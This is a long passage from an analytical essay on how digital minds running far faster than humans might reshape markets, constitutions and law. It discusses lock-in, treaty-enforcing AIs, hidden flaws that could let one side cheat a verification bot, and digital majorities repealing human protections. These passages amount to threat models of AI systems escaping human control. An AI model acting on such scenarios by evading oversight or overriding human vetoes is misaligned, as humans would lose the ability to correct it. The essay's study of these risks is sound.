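Hanson expects speeds to vary widely around the typical one, clustering in classes about eight times apart. The classes next to k = 1,000 would run at about 125 and 8,000. Managers would be among the faster minds because a fast mind can coordinate more tasks. While workers at k = 1,000 experience an eight-hour day, a boss at k = 8,000 experiences 64 hours, enough to spend an hour with each of several dozen subordinates. Each subordinate would speed up to the boss's speed for the meeting and miss only seven and a half minutes of their colleagues' day.

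Programmers would also run fast. The parts of a large program depend on one another, so writing one is closer to the tasks in the table's sequential column. Hanson suggests that a single very fast em might spend a subjective lifetime on one system. At k = 8,000, a fifty-year project would take a little over two days. If two companies were racing to release similar software, the slower one could lose the whole market by finishing two days late.

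A mind that moves physical things gains little from thinking faster than they can respond. Hanson calculates that the natural robot body for an em at k = 1,000 would be about a millimetre tall, because small limbs react quickly. By the same logic, a human-sized machine suits a mind running at human speed, and the manager of a dam or a cargo ship could run even slower.

Retirees would run slowly because it costs less. An em at a thousandth of human speed would cost a millionth as much as one at a thousand times human speed. But if the em era lasted two calendar years, that retiree would experience less than one subjective day. Anyone with savings would therefore have a reason unrelated to work to buy more speed. Shulman and Bostrom point out that speed lets a digital mind turn wealth into extra years of life far more efficiently than humans usually can.

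### When the first to act wins

Competition could force digital minds to run faster than they would like. Suppose two firms want a contract worth $100, and it goes to whichever produces a sound offer first, with a coin toss if they tie. As long as a piece of thinking costs the same at any speed, either firm can double its speed at no extra cost, and the other can match it. Both will keep speeding up until going faster makes the same thinking cost more.

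From there the race becomes expensive. Say the offer costs $10 to prepare, and each further doubling of speed doubles that cost. If neither firm speeds up, each makes $40 on average. If only one does, it makes $80 and the other loses $10. So both speed up, and each makes $30 on average. If both double their speed again, each makes $10. Either firm can still gain by doubling once more, and its rival then does best to drop out.

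The winners of such races can spend their gains on more hardware and more copies. If fast minds started with 1% of a society's wealth, and the ratio of their wealth to everyone else's grew by 10% a month, they would own half of it in about four years. This is the same kind of selection as in the language-model games, and it happens whether or not anybody values speed. How far it goes depends on how much of the economy is a race. Looking after a forest isn't one, but trading, negotiation, research with a single prize and armed conflict plausibly are.

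Competition for speed is best measured in financial trading. People on trading floors and at desks handled most financial transactions as recently as the 1990s and early 2000s, but computers now handle nearly all of them. When the price of American share futures jumps in Chicago, related funds are briefly still on offer elsewhere at the old price, which is now too low. Fast traders race to buy them before the sellers can cancel.

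Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, measured these races using nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange in 2015. Ordinary market data leave out failed orders, so they don't show who lost a race. The exchange's messages include every attempt to buy or cancel that came too late.

For each of Britain's 100 largest listed companies, they found an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner typically beat the next trader by five to ten millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winning message reached the exchange after the first losing one and won only because of small random delays in the exchange's computers. An average race was worth about £2, but races made up 22% of trading volume in these shares.

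Six firms won 82% of the races. Traders outside the top six provided 58% of the offers that racers took but did only about a fifth of the taking, so money flowed from the slower traders to the fastest. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that this works like a tax of about half a basis point, or 50p on every £10,000 traded. Market rules that removed the races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%. Across the world's stock markets, the races are worth about $5 billion a year.

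Trading firms spent heavily to keep up with one another, buying microwave links, undersea cables and sites next to exchanges or on the exchanges' roofs. In about a decade, they went from measuring time in thousandths of a second to millionths and even billionths. Everyone in these races sees the same public news, so the extra speed mostly decides who gets the £2 prize. The prize exists because exchanges process orders one at a time, so one order has to come first even when everyone reacts at the same instant. Processing orders in batches would remove the prize.

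Electronic trading is a mixed precedent for humans. They lost the job of trading but kept their shares, and the switch to electronic markets lowered the cost of trading overall. A tax of half a basis point is far from expropriation. However, the courts and regulators that protected those shares were human institutions and took no part in the race for speed. Trading programs also race to react to obvious signals, which takes very little thought. In a negotiation, a faster mind can work through more of the other side's possible replies, so speed may be worth more there.

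### What buyers pay for speed today

AI companies already sell faster output, but they charge much more for it than Hanson's proportional cost would imply. They charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. If cost were proportional to speed in today's systems, a token would cost the same at any speed.

As of late November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists a fast option for Claude Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the standard price per token. Anthropic used to charge more for the same speedup. *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*, in The Decoder, reports that the option launched on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, at up to six times the standard price. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast runs at up to eight times the standard speed, according to Harris (2026) in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, and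 OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list shows it at six times the standard price.

| Service | Maximum speed-up | Price per token | Cost per hour of continuous output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode at launch | 2.5 times | 6 times | 15 times |
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast mode | 2.5 times | 2 times | 5 times |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | 8 times | 6 times | 48 times |

A budget that buys 1,000 years of thinking at standard speed would buy only 167 years at the Ultrafast price. On any job that divides easily, a team running at standard speed would far outperform an Ultrafast team with the same budget.

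These prices reflect what customers in a hurry are willing to pay, as well as what the service costs to provide. They also move both up and down. OpenAI charges three times the standard price for Ultrafast on its newer GPT-6.2 Astra, but has announced that this will rise to six times in March 2027. The prices are therefore weak evidence of what an emulation would cost to run. They do show that proportional cost is an assumption about future hardware, and that buyers can face a large premium for speed well before they reach any physical limit.

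Customers can easily save money by running AI fast only when the speed is worth the price. Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging and tight deadlines, and standard speed for long tasks that an AI carries out by itself. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) promotes the service as "turning speed into a competitive advantage" and lists system failures and financial research among its suggested uses. OpenAI also takes 40% off some requests if the customer can wait up to eight hours.

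Digital minds could do the same. An em running at k = 1,000 would experience a half-hour wait for a laboratory test as three weeks, so it would make sense for it to pause or slow down until the result came in. It could also run at full speed for the sequential part of a job and then split into slow copies for the rest.

### Politics among minds of different speeds

All this suggests that digital minds would run at different speeds, with the fastest concentrated where being first decides who wins. Politics is partly such a race. A faction that had saved up for extra hardware could run at eight times its usual speed on the day of a coup or a constitutional vote, so a norm's survival could depend on speeds well above the average.

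Mixed speeds also make it hard to count votes. For the price of running one mind at k = 1,000, a faction could run a million copies of it at a thousandth of human speed. If each mind had one vote, the faction would gain 999,999 votes for almost nothing. Hanson thinks that one vote per em would work badly and that weighting votes by speed might be feasible, although it would require intrusive monitoring of everyone's speed. With weighting, the million copies would have the same total vote as the original. But speed costs money, so whoever paid for the most thinking would get the most votes. A human would have a thousandth of a typical em's vote, so humans would lose most of their say even though the rule had a sensible purpose and didn't mention them.

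Leaders would probably be fast. Hanson argues that this makes strong central rulers more feasible among ems than among humans. If voters at k = 1,000 held an election every four subjective years, a ruler at k = 8,000 would have 32 subjective years to prepare for each one. The voters would then be slower than their ruler, as humans are slower than the voters, but by a much smaller factor.

That might give humans some allies. An em at k = 125 has reason to worry about any rule that lets fast minds take from slow ones, and so does every working em that expects to slow down when it retires. Assadi's argument about obsolete AIs and their savings also applies quite well to speed. But Hanson also expects the speed classes to form a status hierarchy, with the fastest at the top, and people near the bottom of a hierarchy don't always side with those below them. Ems could also hope to buy more speed,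 which biological humans can't do.

The effect on a constitution would depend on which class had to agree to change it. If its half-life were 19 subjective years for that class, its half-life in calendar time would be about 21 hours if rulers at k = 8,000 could change it alone, a week if they needed the consent of ordinary ems, and about eight weeks if they also needed the consent of the class at k = 125.

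## Could digital societies be more stable than human ones?

The short half-lives for digital constitutions all assume that digital societies would fail about as often, per subjective year, as human states have. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that they could fail far less often. Once AI can do every job at least as well and as cheaply as a person, they think it could become feasible to build institutions that faithfully pursue almost any set of values for millions of years. Even if those were subjective years, a million of them would span a thousand calendar years at k = 1,000.

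Lock-in means that some important feature of society becomes very unlikely to change for a very long time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that people could bring this about, but not that they will. If they are right, fast thinking would not necessarily end human-protective norms, because the chance of losing those norms in each subjective year could fall by a larger factor than thinking speed rises.

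### Why governments have fallen

*AGI and Lock-in* discusses four past sources of instability: foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology, and internal rebellion.

The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their local allies invaded, and Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before foreign armies defeated it. Outsiders can also unsettle a country without invading it. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns, but it rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Pressure from outsiders would disappear if the world had a single government or something close to one.

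Digital minds need not age, and backup copies would protect them from accidents and assassination, but how much stability this would add is unclear. Caplan has argued that succession was by far the biggest cause of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Sandberg, however, estimated that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if nobody aged. The constitutional record also suggests that ordinary changes of leader do little harm. Owners could bring turnover back by repeatedly deleting minds to make room for newer ones, so stability would require protecting the minds in power from replacement as well as death.

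New technology can change which values succeed. Farming let people live in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such upheavals would stop once there was nothing important left to invent, or earlier if one coalition were so dominant that no invention could help a rival overtake it. If 500 disruptive inventions remain, there are 500 at any value of k. Fast minds would get through them sooner, which would concentrate the danger in fewer calendar years but not necessarily increase the total.

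Coups usually need soldiers or officials to join in or stand aside, and AI systems that fully shared the regime's goals would do neither. A rebellion without inside help would fail if the regime were strong enough. This depends on alignment, which means getting AI systems to reliably pursue the goals people intend. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that in very capable systems. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that enough time and effort would solve the problem, but they don't predict that this will happen in time.

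Removing most of these sources would not be enough. If all four had contributed equally to the fall of constitutions, removing three would lengthen the half-life from 19 subjective years to 76, which is only four weeks of calendar time at k = 1,000. A 99% chance of lasting fifty calendar years at that speed requires a hazard of 1 in 5 million per subjective year. The constitutional hazard is about 1 in 27, so the total would have to fall about 185,000-fold, and every source would have to shrink almost to nothing.

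### Keeping the founders' intent

Preserving the text of a promise is the easy part of making it last. A reply in the forum discussion of *AGI and Lock-in* considers a computer whose memory bits each have about a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping each day. The computer stores five copies of every bit and once a day resets all five to the majority value. Four more sites store the same data in the same way, in case of earthquakes or careless staff. This setup takes 25 times the storage and would give a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data a better than 99.9% chance of surviving a billion years.

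Stray radiation flips bits in stored records at a rate that doesn't depend on how fast digital minds run, so the records are no less safe when the minds run fast. Errors in computation do become more common as minds do more computing, but the extra hardware needed per operation to correct them grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations.

A mind is harder to preserve than a file because its job requires it to learn, and what it learns may change what it wants. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of a book that makes a similar case for lock-in, Hanson objects that immortality doesn't make values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive everyone in them, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't die either, but it "consistently rots". Hanson also doubts that AI systems will keep their values in a separate module that learning can't affect.

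The proposals in *AGI and Lock-in* don't need such a module. They aim to keep an institution stable even if individual minds drift:

- **Resets.** An official who approves pension payments could restart from the same well-tested state every subjective week, and so never build up more than a week of new experience.
- **Fresh copies.** When a hard case comes up, the institution could start an unused copy of a founding mind, brief it and ask for a ruling.
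- **Varied briefings.** Several copies could hear the evidence in different orders. If their rulings differed, that would show that the briefing had influenced the result.
- **Majority votes.** Copies with slightly different backgrounds could judge the same case separately, so that random errors mostly cancelled out.
- **Supervision.** Some jobs require long experience. Copies with less experience could check the work of those who do them.

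Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on how present choices could shape the far future, compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US constitution. Resets weaken the link between speed and drift, because officials don't live through the 50,000 subjective years that their society may experience. But the society still faces new situations at digital speed, and any of them could lead a freshly reset official to make a bad decision.

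Suppose the founders promised every human a home, and 20,000 subjective years later the government proposes to move people into simulated houses. The text of the promise may not settle whether a simulated house counts as a home. A copy of a founder could say what she meant, but she would first have to learn about the new world. A subjective year of study would take less than nine hours at k = 1,000, so there would be time to brief her carefully. But her values could shift during that year, and whoever wrote the briefing could steer her towards an answer. Steering would be harder if the founders' copies helped choose the briefings.

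Majority votes don't help when every copy makes the same mistake. In the forum discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, one reader imagined an argument that exploits a flaw in reasoning common to all of a civilization's AIs. More copies would only add votes for the wrong answer, much as a slight shared bias decided the outcome in large groups of language-model agents. Another commenter, apparently one of that report's authors, broadly agreed and suggested repeating the reasoning under many different conditions and having many different people and AIs review it.

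An institution could also refuse to hear unfamiliar arguments, or halt progress in philosophy and technology. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are especially confident that a civilization could last millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by stagnating. But most societies would sacrifice a lot by stagnating to keep a promise to humans.

They also warn that frequently resetting human minds would raise severe ethical problems. Emulations are human minds, and powerful ones would be unlikely to agree to lose their memories every week. Resets seem more workable in a society whose officials are AIs built for the role.

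### AI enforcers

The Kiowa and Comanche treaty had no independent enforcer. Bostrom and Shulman suggest giving that role to "treaty bots", AIs built to uphold a particular treaty, constitution or law, including one that protects a minority. An exact copy of a treaty bot would have the same commitment. For many purposes, a treaty bot would need at least human-level intelligence, because it would have to judge what counts as a breach.

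Two sides that distrust each other could build the enforcement bot together and make sure both understood how it worked. That fails if one side can hide a flaw that the other can't find. Or the less skilled side could design the bot and the more skilled side inspect it, but then the designers might not be able to make a good enough one. Humans bargaining with minds at k = 1,000 would probably be the less skilled side. Their position would be stronger if they built the bot before the skill gap opened.

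Hidden flaws are a realistic worry even among humans. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest based on nuclear disarmament. Entrants had to write harmless-looking code that checked whether an object was a real warhead but secretly accepted fakes. The winning program changed how many bytes of data it analysed, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass. A state could have used it to get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Assadi also points out that AIs based on neural networks may understand their own workings little better than people understand their brains, which would make it hard for them to prove their intentions to one another.

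Forethought is more optimistic, arguing that two countries could in principle bind themselves to a treaty indefinitely if they could verify that every military and police AI on both sides was aligned with it. But one unchecked army could undo the agreement. An enforcer strong enough to stop a coup could also carry one out, so Bostrom and Shulman want several groups in society to control autonomous security forces jointly.

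### What if many digital populations compete?

For stability over millions of years, *AGI and Lock-in* assumes a dominant institution, one with uncontested military and economic superiority. A large majority of the world's powers would have to agree to set it up and arm it. It could then run enough loyal AIs to outnumber all humans and disloyal AIs combined, so that each of them could be watched by a loyal AI if necessary.

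Without such an institution, a society that keeps its promises to humans may have to compete with others that don't. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, considers this kind of competition the source of change most likely to persist. Technology could greatly reduce other sources, such as ageing, natural disasters and a government's inability to see what its people are doing. But digital societies could still attack one another, and the most aggressive and hardest-working minds might come to dominate. Karnofsky had argued in an earlier series of essays that lock-in was possible, but he calls this one of the less developed parts of the series and says he is "far from confident" in his thinking.

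Competition might end anyway. Karnofsky suggests that a lead of a few months in advanced AI could be worth centuries of progress, which might let one power take over. Rival powers could also divide up territory by agreement, or find that defence is much easier than attack. Assadi similarly finds it hard to see what could stop competitive pressure except a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders.

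His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Nobody chose this outcome for humanity. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands, perhaps including the Andamanese in the Indian Ocean, kept their way of life because farmers could not reach them.

The more it costs to protect humans, the more strongly competition would work against it. Suppose a society spends 1% of its growth on humans, so its economy doubles 99 times while its rivals' economies double 100 times. The rivals' economies have then grown about 10³⁰-fold but are only twice as large as its own. If the cost is 0.01%, which Bostrom and Shulman think could still make humans immensely rich, the rivals' economies end up only 0.7% larger. But protecting humans would take so small a share only once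 the economy was huge. At the start, humans would own most of the wealth, and a society that seized it could gain a large lead at once.

In the forum discussion, the reply to a question about rivalry concedes that competition among several powers could prevent lock-in, but says there is some chance that they would agree on a joint institution, or that each would become stable and their dealings with one another predictable. Hanson is more sceptical. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he argues that only a very sudden leap in AI seems capable of putting one power in permanent control, which he considers unlikely. He also warns that a central power able to restrain competition might itself freeze everyone's values.

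### Stability can protect an injustice

A founding law that left humans out would last as long as one that protected them. Forethought imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the government, the police and the army with copies of himself. Without outside interference, his regime could have lasted indefinitely. A strong advantage for defenders would likewise shield a society from its rivals and critics, whether it protected humans or abused them.

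Less extreme founders could also do lasting damage by building their own moral errors into the minds that come after them. Black Southerners effectively regained the vote in 1965 because American politics could still change. Officials whose views were repeatedly reset to those of 1890 would have been much harder to persuade.

One answer is to block every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Bostrom and Shulman similarly warn against making too many specific permanent choices early. They suggest letting saved earlier versions of a mind veto later changes to it. But most voters in a digital society would probably be digital, so if votes can change anything, they could end human protections. Exempting those protections from votes would leave nobody able to correct a mistake in them.

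### Which methods could reach 1 in 5 million?

The table compares five threats with that target. The storage figure comes from the petabyte example. The natural catastrophe figure comes from Ord's estimate, cited in *AGI and Lock-in*, of about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century that such catastrophes destroy humanity or permanently end civilization. The other three figures are illustrations that assume one hard case per subjective year, nine copies that each independently misjudge 1% of cases, a shared flaw that affects one case in 10,000, and one attack every 10,000 subjective years with a 1% chance of ending the protection.

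| Threat | Hazard per subjective year | Low enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted records | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | Yes |
| Natural catastrophe | 1 in a billion | Yes |
| Random errors by a majority of nine copies | 1 in 80 million | Yes |
| A flaw shared by every copy | 1 in 10,000 | No |
| Attack by a rival society | 1 in a million | No |

Storage and backups pass easily because the dangers they guard against mostly depend on calendar time rather than on how fast the minds run. Majority votes among copies pass only if the copies make different mistakes. Shared flaws and rivals are the hard cases, and they could be much more or less dangerous than these made-up figures suggest. A dominant institution could remove the rivals, but a flaw in its own AIs would then be more dangerous.

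Doubt about alignment alone can use up the whole risk allowance. If there is a 1% chance that the enforcers have a hidden defect that will end the protection within fifty years, the protection's chance of survival is at most 99% before counting any other risk. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it only "more likely than not" that an institution could practically eliminate unwanted drift. That is far short of 99%, but still much higher than the 0.005% chance of survival under Caplan's assumed risk.

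An institution might not need to be this stable from the start. Forethought describes leaders who secure their power for ten years, use that time to secure it for another twenty, then for forty, and so on. Thirteen stages, starting with ten subjective years, would cover fifty calendar years at k = 1,000. For a 99% chance of completing them all, each stage could have about a 1 in 1,300 chance of failing. The hazard could then start at about 1 in 13,000 per subjective year, though it would have to fall to about 1 in 50 million by the last stage. But the first stage would last less than four calendar days, and the first seven together would last about fifteen months. Digital minds would have to make most of the early improvements before a human legislature could review them.

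## What happens when technology changes faster than law?

Legislatures already have trouble keeping up with technologies that people develop at human speed. The tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it is called the pacing problem. The legal scholar Gary Marchant argues in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* that technology is speeding up while legislatures, regulators and courts are, if anything, slowing down. This leaves some technologies under obsolete rules and others under none.

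In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a related problem. Early in a technology's life it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have arranged their lives and businesses around the technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that by then, groups with an interest in keeping the technology have formed and obstruct attempts to control it.

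Leaded petrol is a good example of a technology that spread faster than the law responded. American companies began selling it in 1923. Five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery the next year, and public health experts warned about exhaust fumes, but the government let sales continue. Over the following decades, oil companies built refineries to make leaded petrol and carmakers designed engines to run on it. The first federal limits came in 1973, and a ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996.

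### Noticing, deciding and enforcing

The pacing problem combines delays in noticing a problem, making a rule about it, and getting people to follow the rule. With leaded petrol, 49 years passed between the refinery deaths and the first federal limits, and another 23 passed before the ban.

The European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, shows the later lags more clearly. Most of the dates below come from the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

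| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the law |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final text |
| August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, start to apply |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes postponing the rules for high-risk systems |
| July 2026 | The postponement comes into force |
| December 2027 | Rules start for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring (originally August 2026) |
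| August 2028 | Rules start for high-risk AI built into regulated products (originally August 2027), and the whole law applies |

If the EU keeps to these dates, the law will have taken more than seven years to go from proposal to full application. A lack of technical standards caused part of the delay. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to specify how companies could comply. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard.

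Even postponing the deadlines took more than eight months. The Commission submitted the proposal on 19 November 2025, according to the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It came into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports, six days before the first of the deadlines it moved.

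### Is slow law always a problem?

Much new technology doesn't need new law. Fraud is a crime whether the fraudster uses a letter or a chatbot. Courts can also extend old principles without waiting for a legislature. In 1916 New York's highest court held Buick responsible for injuries to a driver hurt when a wheel on his car collapsed, although he had bought the car from a dealer and had no contract with Buick.

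Delay can also keep out bad rules. In *Can democracy cope with an age of impatience?* (Engelsberg Ideas), Elise Morrison argues that a public used to instant results pushes governments to act on little information. Parliamentary scrutiny and judicial review then look like obstacles instead of safeguards.

The AI Act supports the case for delay. The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and had 100 million users within two months, as the political scientist Van Kersbergen notes in *High Speed Society, Slow Motion Democracy*. Because the law was still under negotiation, the Council and the Parliament could add the missing chapter. If the EU had moved faster, it would have finished a law that didn't cover the most widely used kind of AI. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the law's requirements for high-risk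 systems are too strict and that the postponement added time without fixing this, which would mean that speed was not the main problem.

Van Kersbergen thinks fast change leaves democracies with two bad options. They can bypass their own procedures to act in time, or keep the procedures and fall behind.

### Do the proposed remedies work?

Reformers have suggested several ways to shorten the lags:

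- **Sunset clauses** make a law expire on a set date unless lawmakers renew it.
- **Regulatory sandboxes** let companies test products under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed.
- **Soft law** consists of codes of practice and guidelines that are quicker to write than legislation but don't bind anyone in the same way.
- **Standing expert bodies** follow a technology continuously, so that lawmakers don't have to start from nothing.

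Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, recommends a similar approach that it calls experimental governance, in which regulators and developers work together from the start. All these ideas address Collingridge's dilemma by helping regulators learn sooner or making rules easier to change later.

There is little evidence that soft law, regulatory sandboxes or sunset clauses shorten the lag between technology and law, and the EU's experience is mixed. Soft law has done best. By October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested formal standards for general-purpose models, but companies could already follow a code of practice. The code has less legal force, because only companies that meet a formal standard are presumed to comply with the law. Sandboxes, which are supposed to reduce the lag, have themselves been delayed. Each member state now has until August 2027 to open one, a year longer than the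 original law allowed. A sunset clause guarantees that lawmakers will reconsider a rule by a certain date, but it doesn't help them write the next one faster.

The EU AI Act's expert bodies have only just started work. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Advisory Forum adopted its rules of procedure in November 2026, at its second meeting. The AI Board, where member states coordinate, met two days later and expects to meet next in early March. Meanwhile, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred at their companies in recent months and where these had affected the EU. A regulator that depends on companies for such basic facts will learn about incidents late, even if it can make rules quickly.

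### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Machines sometimes finish acting before any supervisor can respond. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour.

At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a fund manager's program began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth over $4 billion. E-minis are futures that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, each minute, the program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. That rule created a feedback loop. High-frequency traders bought contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

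By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that longer-term investors had sold about 80,000 and bought only about 50,000. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

At 2:45:28, software at CME, the Chicago exchange where E-minis trade, paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades went through. IFM (2011) notes that the pause began exactly when the contract reached its low for the day. Buyers came back and prices started to rise, even though the program kept selling until 2:51.

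Individual shares took longer to recover. Many automated traders had stopped trading, and a few shares briefly sold for a penny and others for $100,000. By 3:00 p.m. most prices were close to normal. The Dow Jones index, which had fallen by nearly 1,000 points, ended the day down 348, according to *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

An automatic rule that the exchange had installed beforehand stopped the fall in futures, without any official having to decide anything. But the final report on the crash took 147 days, about 16,000 times as long as the thirteen minutes between the start of the sale and the pause. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) shows that the two American market regulators published preliminary findings on 18 May and final ones on 30 September. Investigators had to reconstruct trading in over 19 billion shares, with price quotes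 for every millisecond of the day, according to Euromoney's *FX comment*.

The regulators approved automatic pauses for individual shares in June, before the explanation was ready. They also missed the large fake sell orders that a British trader, Navinder Sarao, had placed that day. The 2010 report did not mention the orders, and American prosecutors charged him over them in 2015.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

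PHP is a programming language used by about 70% of the world's websites. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let a stranger run code on a web server.

According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), one of its developers saw the first signs of a security problem in 2024. Nobody then knew how to exploit it, and every possible fix had drawbacks. The security team made decisions by consensus and feared choosing the wrong fix, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls this a structural failure.

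AI helped show how serious one software flaw was. On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif, working with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reported a way to use it to take over servers, and OpenAI independently reported the same flaw. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) describes about ten weeks of secret work on a fix that changed some 200 files and added over 10,000 lines.

Attackers first tried to exploit the flaws on 17 October, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, two days before the planned release of the patches, the flaws' official identification numbers began circulating online. Calif then accidentally published a video of its own attack. The maintainers brought the release forward to 13:40 UTC on 21 October, according to EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026), less than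 23 hours after the leak.

Publishing a fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and AI can help them use that information to build a working attack. When PHP released fixes for two critical flaws, everyone who ran PHP therefore had to install them before attackers could work backwards from them. Mass attack activity began soon after the release. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that many website operators meanwhile spent the day finding out whether they used PHP at all. Some European governments took servers offline.

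The defenders seem to have held off attackers at first, partly by luck. In the second week, the security analyst Adrian Sanabria knew of successful attacks on decoy servers but of no real breaches, and said the flaws were very hard to exploit. Irei asks whether the industry overreacted (*PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026). But the October fix was incomplete, and Arghire reports that the maintainers had to repair it in November along with other critical flaws (*PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

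Human judgement remained the slowest part of handling security reports. Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that no report gets a verdict until a team member has read it and tried to reproduce the problem. AI has made reports much easier to produce. Between July and October the team dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

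### Which lessons carry over to digital politics?

The table converts these delays into the subjective time that a society at k = 1,000 would live through.

| Delay | Calendar time | Subjective time at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in E-mini trading | 5 seconds | 83 minutes |
| PHP leak to emergency release | Under 23 hours | 2.6 years |
| Flash Crash to final report | 147 days | 400 years |
| Postponing the AI Act's deadlines | 8 months | 680 years |
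| AI Act, from proposal to full application | 7 years 3 months | 7,300 years |

If digital constitutions had a half-life of seven days, one in force on the day of a crisis would have about a 1 in 2 million chance of lasting until human investigators published their report 147 days later.

The literature on the pacing problem, however, is about technologies that humans govern. Oil companies could lobby against limits on lead, but the petrol itself had no political power. Digital minds might be legislators, judges and police as well as subjects of the law. If a digital legislature kept pace with digital inventors, its laws would change faster than the humans living under them could follow.

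Sunset clauses are meant to keep laws from becoming outdated, but they would be dangerous for humans who depend on a property right staying the same. If a protection came up for renewal every ten subjective years, digital legislators at k = 1,000 would vote on it about every four calendar days, and it would lapse the first time its supporters lost. General wording would help a protection cover new kinds of property, as the sceptics expect, but only while the judges interpreting it were sympathetic to humans.

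Collingridge's dilemma is harsher with digital minds, because the groups with an interest in resisting control would be the digital minds themselves, and they could become entrenched within days. That is a reason to settle human protections before digital minds hold office, but that is also when humans know least about which protections they will need. Collingridge recommended decisions that people can reverse if they turn out badly, but a digital majority could then repeal the human protections.

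The five-second pause is the most encouraging precedent, because a rule written by slow humans worked at machine speed. It worked partly because the trading programs had no say in whether the exchange kept it. Less encouragingly, the PHP team has responded to its own delays by starting to move from consensus to majority decisions, so that one member's doubts can no longer hold up an urgent fix. This is sensible for a security team, but digital legislators could use the same argument against a human veto, and in a real emergency they might be right.

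## Could humans notice erosion and respond in time?

A veto protects humans only if they can use it before a change is final. To do that, they would have to notice the change, work out what it means, agree on a response, and act.

Governments lost time at each of these steps during the COVID-19 pandemic. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Carl Shulman recalls that local officials in Wuhan may have held back early reports to avoid a panic. The American public health agency botched its own test while preventing others from testing. European governments haggled over vaccine prices. Committees broke for the weekend when they could have decided three days sooner, a delay of about eight subjective years at k = 1,000.

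There are no standard figures for how long each step takes, so the table uses one real example of each. The figure for Hungary's next constitution comes from *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a briefing by the campaign group D-Hub.

| Step | Example | Calendar time | k = 10 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observing | Waiting for an annual report on democracy | Up to 1 year | 10 years | 1,000 years |
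| Interpreting | The final report on the Flash Crash | 147 days | 4 years | 400 years |
| Agreeing | Drafting Hungary's next constitution | 12 to 18 months | 10 to 15 years | 1,000 to 1,500 years |
| Acting | From the AI Act's publication to its rules for general-purpose models | 13 months | 11 years | 1,100 years |
| Total | | About 3 years 9 months | 37 years | 3,700 years |

### Thirteen days

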